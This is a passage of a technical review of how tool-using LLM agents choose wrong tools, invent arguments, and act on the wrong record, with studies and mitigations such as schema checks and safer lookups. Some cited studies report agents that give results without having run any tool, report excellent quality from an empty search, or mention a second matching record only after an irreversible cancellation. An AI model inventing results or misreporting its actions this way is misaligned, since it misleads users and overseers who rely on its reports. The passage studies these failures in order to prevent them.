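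It is less clear that the model's internal state identifies the right tool in these cases. Wu and colleagues found that a simple text-matching model, given only the request, identified the right tool about as accurately as their method, which uses the larger model's internal state. The internal signal may therefore reflect the subject of the request, and so may attention to the right definition. The subject would separate email tools from calendar tools but would not help much in choosing between `create_draft` and `send_email`. On a benchmark where all the candidate tools were similar, their method did worse than the text-matching model for two of three language models.

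An experiment that varied both the tool descriptions and the number of tools could settle much of this, if the models wrote their calls freely and the researchers recorded internal signals as well as choices. Poor information would be the better explanation if clearer descriptions widened the internal gap between the two closest tools and corrected the calls. Chen's explanation would be better if the models still chose wrongly from a short, well-described list while their internal state clearly favoured the right tool. The experiment would need models whose internals researchers can inspect, which excludes the leading closed models.

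### How many tools to show

If crowding causes errors, a developer can show the model fewer tools, at the risk of leaving out the right one. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They pooled 370 functions from BFCL, ranked them for each request by word matching, and showed the model either the top five or a shorter list whose length varied with the request. The model had to choose exactly one tool.

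| List | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| varying length, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The model chose more accurately from the shorter lists, but the five-tool list did slightly better overall because it included the right tool more often. Each accuracy figure counts only the requests for which that list included the right tool, so the figures cover different requests, and those the shorter lists missed were probably harder. For 23 requests, the ranking put the right tool second to fifth. The model chose correctly for 60.9% of these from the five-tool list. The shorter, varying lists included the right tool for only 62.3% of them, and the model chose it 76.8% of the time when it was there, so it chose correctly for about 48% overall.

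Some of the wrong choices may also have been harmless, because the pooled functions included near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and the scoring accepted only one of them. Leaving out the right tool can do more damage when the tools change records. An office agent that has to choose a tool and sees `upsert_customer` but not `update_customer` will use the upsert.

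### Showing only the next tool

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) select tools by what the task needs next. They give each tool a short contract that lists the information it requires, *R*, and the information or result it produces, *E*. A program keeps a set *s* of what the agent has so far. A tool is usable if *s* contains everything in *R*, and using it adds *E* to *s*. The program searches for the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal and shows the model only the first tool in it. After each call, the program updates *s* and searches again.

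For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", the agent starts with a date, an event description and a new time, and the goal is `event_updated`. The `update_event` tool needs an event ID, which `search_events` produces, so the model first has access only to `search_events` and then only to `update_event`. It never has access to `create_event` or `delete_event`. For a request to find an email and draft a reply, the sequence is `search_emails`, `read_email` and `create_draft`, and `send_email` stays hidden.

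Babu and Iyer tested this on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with 100 invented tools and four models. The tools returned prepared outputs.

| What the model saw | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Premature actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 |
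| every tool usable at that point | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| every tool in the shortest sequence | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| only the next tool | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A premature action here means a write, send, update, share or delete that comes too early. With all tools visible, the rate was 0.03, or about 12 premature actions in 408 runs, so few of the wrong choices were of this more dangerous kind. The keyword lists did worse than showing every tool, which suggests that a short list helps only if it contains the right tools.

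The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks with all 100 tools in view and 94% with only the next one. Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with all the tools in view, so its main gain was a drop from 24,858 tokens per task to 1,819. Current models are stronger than either, so they may gain little accuracy on tasks this simple.

The synthetic setting makes the method look better at resolving ambiguity than it is. Each task comes with a goal such as `event_updated`, which settles the choice between updating and creating before the model sees any tools. The model then sees only one tool, so it can hardly choose the wrong one. In practice, the system must first turn the user's words into a goal, and "write to her to confirm" could mean drafting an email or sending one. If the system chooses the wrong goal, the filter will hide the right tool.

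The contracts can fail in a similar way. In the dentist example, the method works because `search_events` is the only tool that supplies an event ID. But creating an event in a real calendar usually returns an ID too. A contract that listed this would allow a second sequence of the same length, `create_event` then `update_event`, which is the mistake the agent made with INC_101. To exclude it, the contract has to distinguish the ID of the existing appointment from the ID of any appointment. Babu and Iyer's method can also add a penalty for risky tools, which could favour the search, but their main experiments counted only steps.

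## Invented tools, parameters and values

The agent that created INC_101 called real tools with valid arguments. Models also write calls that refer to things that do not exist or that nobody mentioned. This section separates four such errors because checking a call against the schema catches only some of them.

| Error | Example from the office agent | Does the schema expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| nonexistent tool | calls `edit_customer` | yes, the name is not on the list of tools |
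| undefined parameter | passes `postal_address` to `update_customer` | yes, if the schema forbids unlisted parameters |
| wrong type | passes the number 1187 as `customer_id`, which takes text | yes |
| unsupported value | passes "C-1042", an ID found in neither the request nor any result | no |

### What a schema can rule out

Schema validation happens after the model writes a call and before the call runs. The harness or the server checks that the output is well-formed, finds the named tool on its list, and compares the arguments with that tool's schema. The call must include every required parameter and no unlisted ones, and each value must have the right type. If a check fails, the model gets an error and can try again. The check for unlisted parameters depends on the line `"additionalProperties": false`, because JSON Schema accepts extra parameters by default. Without that line, a call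 that passes Maria's new address as `postal_address` is valid, and the server might ignore the address and report success.

Constrained decoding prevents the same errors while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program keeps track of how far the output has got through the schema. It sets the probability of any token that would make the call invalid to zero, and scales up the others so that they again add up to one. If *V* is the set of permitted tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, each permitted token gets the new probability

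*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over every *u* in *V*.

Suppose each tool name is a single token, and the model gives `edit_customer` a probability of 50%, `update_customer` 30% and `upsert_customer` 20%. Since `edit_customer` is not on the list, its probability drops to zero and the other two rise to 60% and 40%. If the model picks `update_customer`, the only parameters it can write are `customer_id`, `email` and `address`. The value of `customer_id` must start with a quotation mark, so it can't be the number 1187.

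Any text is valid inside the quotation marks. "C-1187" and "C-1042" both satisfy the schema, because it holds no information about which customers exist or what the user said. A stricter schema could require a C, a hyphen and four digits, but "C-1042" has those too. Constrained decoding can even force the model to invent a value. If the model starts an `update_customer` call without having looked Maria up, the schema requires it to write some ID before it can finish the call. The update then fails if no customer has that ID, and otherwise changes another customer's address.

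Constrained decoding can also hide a mistake. In the example above, a model that would have called `edit_customer` has a 40% chance of calling `upsert_customer` instead. Without the constraint, it would probably have received an error and chosen again.

Both techniques are widely available. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) notes that the tool interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic support restrictions on types and permitted values, as do open-source libraries such as Outlines. But not all harnesses use them. The harness in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) showed models the names and descriptions of tools but not their schemas. Models wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`, or copied the placeholder `param` from the sample call. In 79 of 175 runs, GPT-4o-mini wrote at least one call that failed validation.

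### Where invented names come from

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, looked for the source of faulty arguments by damaging an agent's inputs one at a time. Three annotators first sorted the errors of ToolLLaMA, a model trained for tool use, into five types. The researchers then collected 600 runs for each of four models (ToolLLaMA-v2, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Plus) and repeated every run with each of 15 changes: six to the tool's documentation, four to the user's request and five to the results that tools returned.

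| Failure type | What the model does | Change that mattered most, with failure rates across models |
|---|---|---|
| missing information | leaves out a parameter the task needs | deleting the descriptions of required parameters (5% to 22%) |
| redundant information | adds a setting nobody asked for, such as a limit on results | no consistent cause (at most 12.5%) |
| hallucinated name | writes a parameter the tool does not have | none (at most 3.7% under any change) |
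| task deviation | writes a value that does not fit the user's task | deleting a detail from the request (42% to 59%) |
| specification mismatch | writes a value of the wrong type, range or format | stating the wrong type in the documentation (21% to 24%) |

Invented parameter names stayed rare under all 15 changes to the inputs, so Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to the model itself. The experiment supports this only in part, because none of the changes renamed a parameter or withheld its name. Those changes are the most likely to produce wrong names, and withholding the schema did produce them in Gurram's harness.

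The high rates of task deviation also need correcting for a baseline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini deviated in 19% to 20% of runs when only the naming style of the keys in tool results changed, which should be harmless. ToolLLaMA deviated in less than 1% of runs after the same change but in 55% after a detail was deleted from the request, so incomplete requests do increase deviation.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both results. They removed the list of tools from 300 requests and asked six open models, ten times per request, to write a call anyway. The most common tool name for a request made up 61% to 78% of the answers on average, depending on the model, so each model has a fairly consistent default name for a given job. These defaults do no harm when they match the real tools.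 The team then replaced the default tool with one that did the same job under another name and a reworded description. Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 18% of cases where its preference for the default was weakest and in 79% where it was strongest. Invented names therefore come from the model, but they appear when the available tools differ from its defaults.

The same happens with much newer models. Qi and colleagues took about 1,000 requests from two standard benchmarks and changed how the correct tool appeared. In one version, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch` but kept its description, "Send an email to a recipient". In another, its parameters `recipient`, `subject` and `message` became `target_addr`, `msg_title` and `content_payload`. Every tool list included the correct tool and had at most ten tools in total.

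| Model | Original tool | Tool renamed | Parameters renamed | Name, description and parameters changed | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 28.4% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 22.6% | 34.3% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 39.1% | 20.3% |

The two columns with changed parameters count errors in both arguments and tool choice, while the others count only tool choice. Choosing a real but unsuitable tool also counts as an error, so a harness that rejects unknown names would catch only some of these errors. All four models ran with their reasoning mode off, and the rates could be different with it on. Still, one strong model's error rate rose from 4% of requests with conventional names to 20% after a single renaming, which is a good reason to give a mail tool an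 ordinary name instead of one like `msg_dispatch`.

### Requests that leave something out

Incomplete requests are common. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write a request for each of 100 tools while looking at the tools' documentation. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked information the tool needed, such as "Set an alarm to wake me up" with no time. Another 17.3% contained wrong information, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% were ambiguous.

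The team used these categories to build NoisyToolBench, a set of 200 faulty requests, each paired with the questions an agent ought to ask. Models tended to make up missing arguments. The researchers attributed this to next-token training, which teaches a model to produce a plausible argument whether or not it has any basis. Prompting the model to check for missing details before every call and ask the user about them improved results significantly. NoisyToolBench predates current models by two years, so it is better evidence of what people leave out than of how often an agent today would guess. The volunteers may also have written more complete requests than ordinary users do, since they could see which details each tool required.

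An agent doesn't always need to ask the user for a missing detail. Xiong and colleagues found that models sometimes recovered one by calling another tool. The office agent should do that when it needs Maria's customer ID, since `find_customer` will supply it. It has no tool for finding a missing postcode, so it has to ask or leave the postcode out.

### The bonding station with no recorded faults

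Chethan describes an agent that did neither when it analysed data from a simulated factory. Its tools accepted any text as a station's identifier. When asked about faults at the bonding station, the agent searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search matched nothing, and the agent took the empty result to mean that the station had no recorded faults. It reported that quality there was excellent, although the bonding station had the highest fault rate on the line that week.

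This error could cause damage without a write operation, because a manager who reads such a report has no reason to inspect the station. The empty result was ambiguous, like the failed search for INC_051, and the tool could have prevented this by returning "unknown station".

Chethan measured how often this happens by asking the model Qwen3-32B 72 ordinary questions, one for each of 12 tools in each of six simulated settings, including aerospace, drug manufacturing and warehousing. When parameters accepted free text, the model invented the identifier in 31 cases (43%), with values such as "TABLET-PRESS-1" and "CNC-BAY-A". Only 14 answers were correct. The paper's table counts 27 cases with empty results separately from the 31 inventions, but its text includes them among the 31.

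The remedy is a file for each factory that lists its stations, products, suppliers and fault codes and how they relate. The harness puts the valid identifiers from this file into the tool's schema as a list of permitted values, so the schema for a station accepts only S1 to S6. It also checks each identifier before the query runs. If the agent passes "BOND-1", the harness rejects the call and returns the valid options, and the agent can try again with S4. With the lists in place, the model invented no identifiers and answered all 72 questions correctly.

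A list of permitted values works so well here because it lets the schema expose an unsupported value as an error. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list, without information about how stations and fault codes relate, would probably have removed most of the inventions. The experiment compared the full system only with free text, the weakest alternative, and not with a search tool or a few sample identifiers in the prompt.

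A schema can also list only so many values. Five of the six settings had six stations and the sixth had 14, but no schema can list a company's 100,000 customers. For the office agent, the harness could permit only the customer IDs that `find_customer` has returned in the current conversation. That would block "C-1042", but it wouldn't help the agent choose between two customers named Maria Keller.

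Relying on the agent to notice a bad value from the result is risky. Gurram let seven models write their first tool call, then replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as another city, another patient or a nonexistent event, before the call ran. Across 1,085 pairs of runs of the same task with and without the change, the change raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In 286 pairs a correct outcome became a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the right value. It had usually just written the right value itself, and it could have seen that the result didn't match its request. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, and current ones may check results more carefully.

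Agents can invent a tool's result as well as its arguments. Gurram also counted runs in which an agent reported results without having run any tool, and found rates from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The harness largely caused this, because models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and it accepted the answer without running the call. When Qwen2.5-14B used its built-in format for tool calls instead, the share of its runs with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. A harness can prevent this kind of invention by stopping the model as soon as it has written a call and waiting for the real result.

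### Whether reasoning makes invention more likely

Developers train models to reason, or write out intermediate steps before answering or acting, because it helps with long tasks. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also makes models invent tools. They took 296 tools from an existing benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write a request for each that only that tool could answer, such as one for the current time in a particular village. They then withheld the tool, leaving the model with either no tools or a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should have said that it could not do the task. A language model judge counted the responses that invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

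| Model | Version | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| | trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| | trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| | trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | standard | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| | trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 96.3% | 100% |
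| Qwen3-8B | reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| | reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| | reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Yin and colleagues base their argument mainly on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained on tool tasks. Both versions were trained with the same data and reward by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The version that had to write out its reasoning before each call became far worse at declining to call a tool. Training on school mathematics alone, with no tools, also raised both rates. Worse instruction-following does not by itself explain the reasoning-trained model's failure to decline, since its score on one test of instruction-following fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tool tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

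These results show that training a small model to reason can badly damage its ability to refrain from calling a tool, but they are weaker evidence that reasoning itself causes the damage. The version that reasoned also learned its training tasks much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28 for the version that called tools directly. If those tasks nearly always had a usable tool, a model that learned them better would also become more inclined to call one. The comparisons with models derived from DeepSeek-R1 are also inexact, because DeepSeek made its 7B model from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 rather than the standard version in the table.

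Qwen3 allows the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. The effect of reasoning there is mostly small. With no tools available, the 8B model's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296. Only its misuse of irrelevant tools rose sharply.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can also help agents work with unreliable tools. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,106 tasks with tools that might time out, return renamed fields or lose part of a call on the way. Qwen-3.5-35B solved 37.2% of the tasks without reasoning and 41.9% with it. On the tasks where calls were damaged on the way to the tool, its success rose from 22.5% to 30.1%. This does not contradict Yin and colleagues, because every task had a solution and Tian and colleagues measured success, not invention. Reasoning may well help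 an agent find a solution when one exists, but also make it more likely to invent one when none does. Testing current models with and without reasoning on a mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks would show how large this trade-off is.

Yin and colleagues tested two ways to reduce hallucination. Instructions in the prompt helped only marginally. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced hallucination meaningfully but also substantially lowered task performance. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but testing two methods isn't enough to establish that.

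### Detecting a bad call from the model's internal state

A model's internal activity might reveal an invented value that neither the schema nor the result exposes. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the list of numbers the model's final layer produces for each token of a call. A small neural network takes the numbers at the start of the function's name, their average over the arguments, and the numbers at the closing bracket, and estimates the probability that the call is wrong. The model already computes these numbers as it writes the call, so the check adds almost no computation, and the harness can block the call or ask the user before anything runs.

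To train the network, the researchers had each model write function calls in response to requests for calculations on subjects such as loans, body mass index and carbon footprints. They labelled a call as wrong if its function or arguments differed from those of a reference call.

| Model | Calls that were wrong | Wrong calls caught | Flagged calls that were wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged nothing |
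|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

The detector's accuracy reaches 86% at best, but it misses nearly half of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls, and for Qwen-7B it is less accurate than a detector that never flags anything. Healy and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which generates the call three times and checks whether the versions agree. This method reached 94% to 95% accuracy and caught 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls, but it needs several times the computation.

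The reported results may also overstate the detector's accuracy. The researchers say they kept a fifth of the calls for testing, yet the figures for two of the models cover all 2,411 calls, which suggests that they include calls from the training set. The errors the detector misses also matter more when an action can't be undone. A calculation with a wrong input is easy to repeat, but a sent email is hard to take back, and an office that let its agent send every email the detector passed would still send many of the bad ones.

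Other methods use the model's internal state or further training to correct calls, not just flag them. Qi and colleagues found that five of these methods reduce errors with the tool definitions their developers tuned them on but increase errors with others, so the average is no better. They call this hallucination escape. Gorilla, which trains a model to use retrieved documentation, is a clear example. Qi and colleagues' own method, EscapeGuard, estimates from the internal state whether the model's expectations conflict with the available tools. If they do, it raises the model's attention to the names and descriptions of all the tools, and later to the schema of the tool the model has picked. Chen's repairs also worked by raising attention, but unlike EscapeGuard, they required the right tool to be identified beforehand.

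| Llama-3.1-8B | Original tool | Tool renamed | Description reworded | Parameters renamed | All three changed | Similar tools added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 46.1% | 59.6% | 38.0% | 41.4% |
| with Gorilla | 13.2% | 58.9% | 34.5% | 44.3% | 66.9% | 42.3% | 43.4% |
| with EscapeGuard | 7.5% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 24.3% | 17.2% |

EscapeGuard also lowered the average error of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a current open model, by 11.6 percentage points. It increases a model's running time by 4% to 6%. Developers cannot use it on closed models they access through an API, because it changes the model's internal computation.

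More attention to the schema reduces errors in parameter names much more than errors in values. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's calls with an invented parameter name fell from 8.7% to 3.5%, while the share with a wrong, missing or badly typed value fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. The schema gives the model the parameter name `customer_id`, but it does not contain the ID of the particular customer.

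## Acting on the wrong record

An agent can copy a real ID correctly from a search result and still act on the wrong person's record. Suppose a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent searches for the name, gets one reservation, FR-5113, and cancels it. It used the right tool with a valid argument, but two reservations match that name, the search returned only the first, and the user meant FR-5832.

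*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this example to study what stops an agent from acting on a false assumption. To test whether agents ask for clarification when they should, researchers usually make the user's request ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues keep the request the same and vary what the search returns.

### When an agent may act

Their standard comes from presupposition theory, the part of linguistics that deals with what speakers take for granted. "The flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits. A listener normally accepts such a claim unless someone objects, and for an agent a tool result can be the objection. An action *a* is permissible if and only if, for every claim φ in Π(*u*),

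σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ *Q*ₐ ∩ *V*ₐ, or φ ∈ *D*ₐ.

Here *u* is the user's instruction, and Π(*u*) is the set of claims the action relies on, whether the user stated or assumed them. Each of the three conditions is a way of dealing with a claim.

- **Seen to hold.** σ is the agent's evidence, meaning all the states of the world that could have produced what it has observed. A claim φ is also a set of states, those in which it is true. σ ⊆ φ means that φ is true in every state the evidence leaves possible.
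- **Settled by the user.** *Q*ₐ contains the claims that the agent has put to the user as open questions. *V*ₐ contains those that the user has decided in favour of the action, or has told the agent to act on as they stand. The claim must be in both sets (∩).
- **Disclosed in time.** *D*ₐ contains the claims that the agent has told the user about while someone can still undo the action.

If a search that lists every match returns one reservation, the agent may cancel it. If the search returns two, the agent has to ask which one the user means. If a search returns only the first match, the agent can't tell whether there are others.

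With such a search, the agent would have to ask before every irreversible action, even when only one record fits. This rule is strict because it applies however rare shared names are. In other approaches, the agent weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking, and a company with few duplicate names might reasonably prefer them. But changing the search to list or count the matches can avoid most of the questions, because the agent can then act without asking whenever there is only one match.

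### Why an agent cannot detect a hidden match

Zhao and colleagues prove that when a search omits a second matching record, no agent can compensate for the omission without asking the user. Their proof compares two cases with the same request, instructions and tools. One reservation matches the name in the first case and two match in the second, but every lookup available to the agent returns the same results in both.

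The agent starts with the same text in both worlds, so its chance of choosing any given lookup first is the same in both. That lookup returns the same result in both worlds, so the agent again has the same text and the same chance of choosing any given next step. This holds after every lookup, so the chance that the agent eventually acts instead of asking is also the same. An agent that cancels 80% of the time when there is one reservation will also cancel 80% of the time when there are two.

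In practice the two worlds may differ slightly, for example in the IDs that a search returns. The proof also shows that if the probability of every set of possible transcripts differs by at most ε between the worlds, so does the chance of acting.

The result also applies to any safeguard that relies only on the transcript, such as an extra instruction or a second model that reviews each call. Such a safeguard can make the agent less likely to act, but it does so by the same amount in both worlds, which means the agent also stops acting in cases where only one reservation exists.

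### Hidden, counted and listed matches

The researchers wrote 16 task templates in 14 domains. Each gives the agent a search tool, a tool for reading a record by its ID, and one irreversible action. The system prompt states only the agent's role. They ran 36 earlier agents 80 times with each kind of search, and ran three newer models on a selection. When two records fit, any action counts as a mistake, because the user has had no chance to say which one they meant.

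| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| the first of two, with no warning | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| the first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| the first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
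| the first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| both | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the agent acted. Only 35 of the earlier agents ran with the note. Hiding the second match made almost no difference to any group, as expected from the proof. The search with no warning had the same description as the one that lists every match, so the agents had no reason to doubt it, and this row tests the tool rather than the agents.

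The 54% is harder to excuse, because an agent that sees a count of two can tell that the user's description is ambiguous and could fetch the second record with one more search call. When the researchers separately asked how many records fit, most earlier agents gave the right number, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Agents that fetched the second record went on to act in 8.4% of runs, compared with 73.9% for those that did not. Some of that difference may arise because more cautious agents are more likely to look. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it fetched the second record in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and its rate of acting fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time there was only one match.

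The newer models always fetched a counted record and then never acted. Their response to the note was less useful than it looks, because they also rarely acted when only one record fitted (4% to 13% of runs). The note gave them no way to tell the two cases apart, so they asked in both. When only the tool's description stated the limit, they still acted in 38% to 81% of runs. A warning seems to work better in the result, where the model reads it just before deciding.

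The earlier agents acted on a counted match 54% of the time. Instructing them to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if several records fit, cut that rate to 9%. Seven of the agents became more selective, but another 16 mostly stopped acting, even when the search listed a single match.

All these rates depend on the bare system prompt and on tasks the researchers built, so the comparisons between rows are better evidence than any single percentage.

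### "It is empty"

Users can also be wrong about the record they name. In a second set of 16 tasks, 31 of the earlier agents received requests such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." In half of the runs the folder contained one item, and the search result showed either the item count or the item itself. Zhao and colleagues repeated these tasks without the second sentence, and they added the false claim "There is only one" to the reservation tasks and repeated those too. The table covers the agents that acted in at least 80% of runs when nothing was wrong.

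| Request | One match, or empty folder | Second match or item counted | Second match or item listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| reservation, no claim (18 agents) | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| reservation, "There is only one" | 98% | 78% | 33% |
| folder, "It is empty" (27 agents) | 95% | 28% | 29% |
| folder, no claim | 83% | 67% | 69% |

In the folder case, agents stopped about as often when given a count as when given a listing. They were also more careful when the user said the folder was empty. They deleted it less often when the claim was false and more often when it was true, and they were about three times as likely to open the contents. Without the claim, deleting a folder that contains an item is not a mistake by the standard, since the user never said it was empty. When the user said "There is only one", agents acted more often, even though the count contradicted the claim. The newer models never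 acted on a false claim of either kind.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust claims about other records unless those records are in view. This fits the figures, but the two sets of tasks also differ in subject, wording and how certain it is that the action is a mistake. Deleting a folder that is not empty is certainly wrong, whereas cancelling one of two reservations may turn out to be right.

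### Undo without disclosure

Under the standard, an undo option justifies acting only if the agent tells the user about its doubt in time. The researchers tested this with 13 earlier agents by describing the action as reversible and adding a tool to restore the record. Several agents that had previously held back acted more often. For example, when the tool's description said that it returned only the first match, three agents' rates of acting rose by 29 to 38 percentage points. Twelve agents acted after seeing a count of two matches, and 11 of them mentioned another match in at most half of those runs. A user who does not know of a second Sophia Silva has no reason to use the undo tool.

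Some agents reported the doubt, but too late. In the runs where Qwen3.5-27B saw a count and then made a permanent cancellation, it mentioned the other reservation 63% of the time, always after the cancellation had gone through.

### How often real searches hide matches

Zhao and colleagues had a model read the code of 418 lookup tools from MCP servers, agent toolkits and benchmarks. Of the 211 server and toolkit tools that limited how many results they returned, 85 didn't indicate when there were more. For 73 of these, the service behind the tool reported that more results existed, but the tool dropped that information. For example, Stripe's service returns a `has_more` field, which its `list_customers` tool leaves out.

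Most of these tools return at least ten records, so a search that matches two customers would show both. The risk is greater for common names with dozens of matches. Only four of the 418 tools clearly returned a single record when several could match, and three of the four came from benchmarks. The sample is not random, so it cannot show how common such tools are, but they do exist in commercial software. Okta's *Search Users* documents a step for searching a Zendesk help desk in automated workflows, with a "Single user" option that returns the first match. Okta recommends this option "when you're looking for a specific user", although a second match matters most in that case.

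The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way for a tool to mark its results as partial. MCP's *Pagination* (2026) defines `nextCursor`, a marker that there is another page to request, but it applies only to lists of tools, prompts and resources, not to the results of tool calls. A finished call is labeled "complete", but the label describes the call and doesn't mean that a search returned every match.

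Agents may also ignore such a sign. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined the logs of one MCP middleware for coding agents and found that no agent had ever requested the second part of a cut-off result. They could not confirm this with logs from elsewhere, and the newer models in Zhao and colleagues' tests did fetch the second page. A tool is safer if its first page includes every record that could match the same name.

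### The other customer in the shop

Zhao and colleagues then tested how agents handle customers who share a name, using tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its retail version has a tool that finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of the 500 retail customers share both, so the original benchmark could not expose the problem. For 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code but a different street. Thirteen earlier agents ran each task, with another model playing the customer.

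They compared the original lookup with three others. The first returned every match, and the second also included each customer's street, with part of the house number masked. The third, the street check, returned no account until the customer gave a matching street. In the figures below, the simulated customer knew their own street, and the rows for the two lookups that return every match average over both orderings of the customers.

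| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, only one such customer | none possible | none possible | 66.0% |
| original, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| original, other customer second | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| every match, with masked streets | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
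| street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With the original lookup, the outcome depended on which customer the shop had stored first. If the other customer came first, agents read that person's profile, took it for the user's, and changed the account in about a quarter of conversations. They might have done so more often if the other account had contained any of the orders the user asked about. The rate also applies only when two customers share a name, so it does not show how often the mistake would happen in a real shop.

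Newer models did little better. When the customer gave only the details in the original task, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7. Neither model changed the wrong account when the lookup returned every match. In the tasks described earlier, both models always noticed a second matching record when the search included it in a count of matches, but here the lookup gave no count.

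Returning every match reduced the wrong changes but created a privacy problem, because agents often opened both profiles to tell the customers apart. Masking the house numbers prevented most of these leaks, but agents then asked the user to pick between the two addresses, naming the other customer's street in 63.7% of the conversations where the researchers could measure this. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends that a system accept only a unique authorised match, and otherwise stop or let the user choose from "sanitized candidate labels". Such labels are hard to write, as the masked addresses show, because they must identify a customer to one person without revealing anything to another.

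Warnings helped much less than changing the lookup. With the original task details, agents changed the wrong account without first questioning it in 211 of 1,131 conversations. A note in the result reduced this to 178, and returning every match reduced it to 19. For the two newer models, the researchers combined the note with a rule that such a match does not identify a customer. The models then made no wrong changes, but only because they made no changes at all. When only one customer had the name, the same combination cut completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2.

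### The street check and its conditions

The street check moves the comparison from the agent to the server. If two customers match the name and zip code, the lookup returns an error with the number of matches and a request for a street address. The agent gets the address from the user and calls the lookup again. The server compares it with the stored addresses and returns an ID only if exactly one matches. The agent never sees the other customer's ID, so it can't change that account or reveal its contents.

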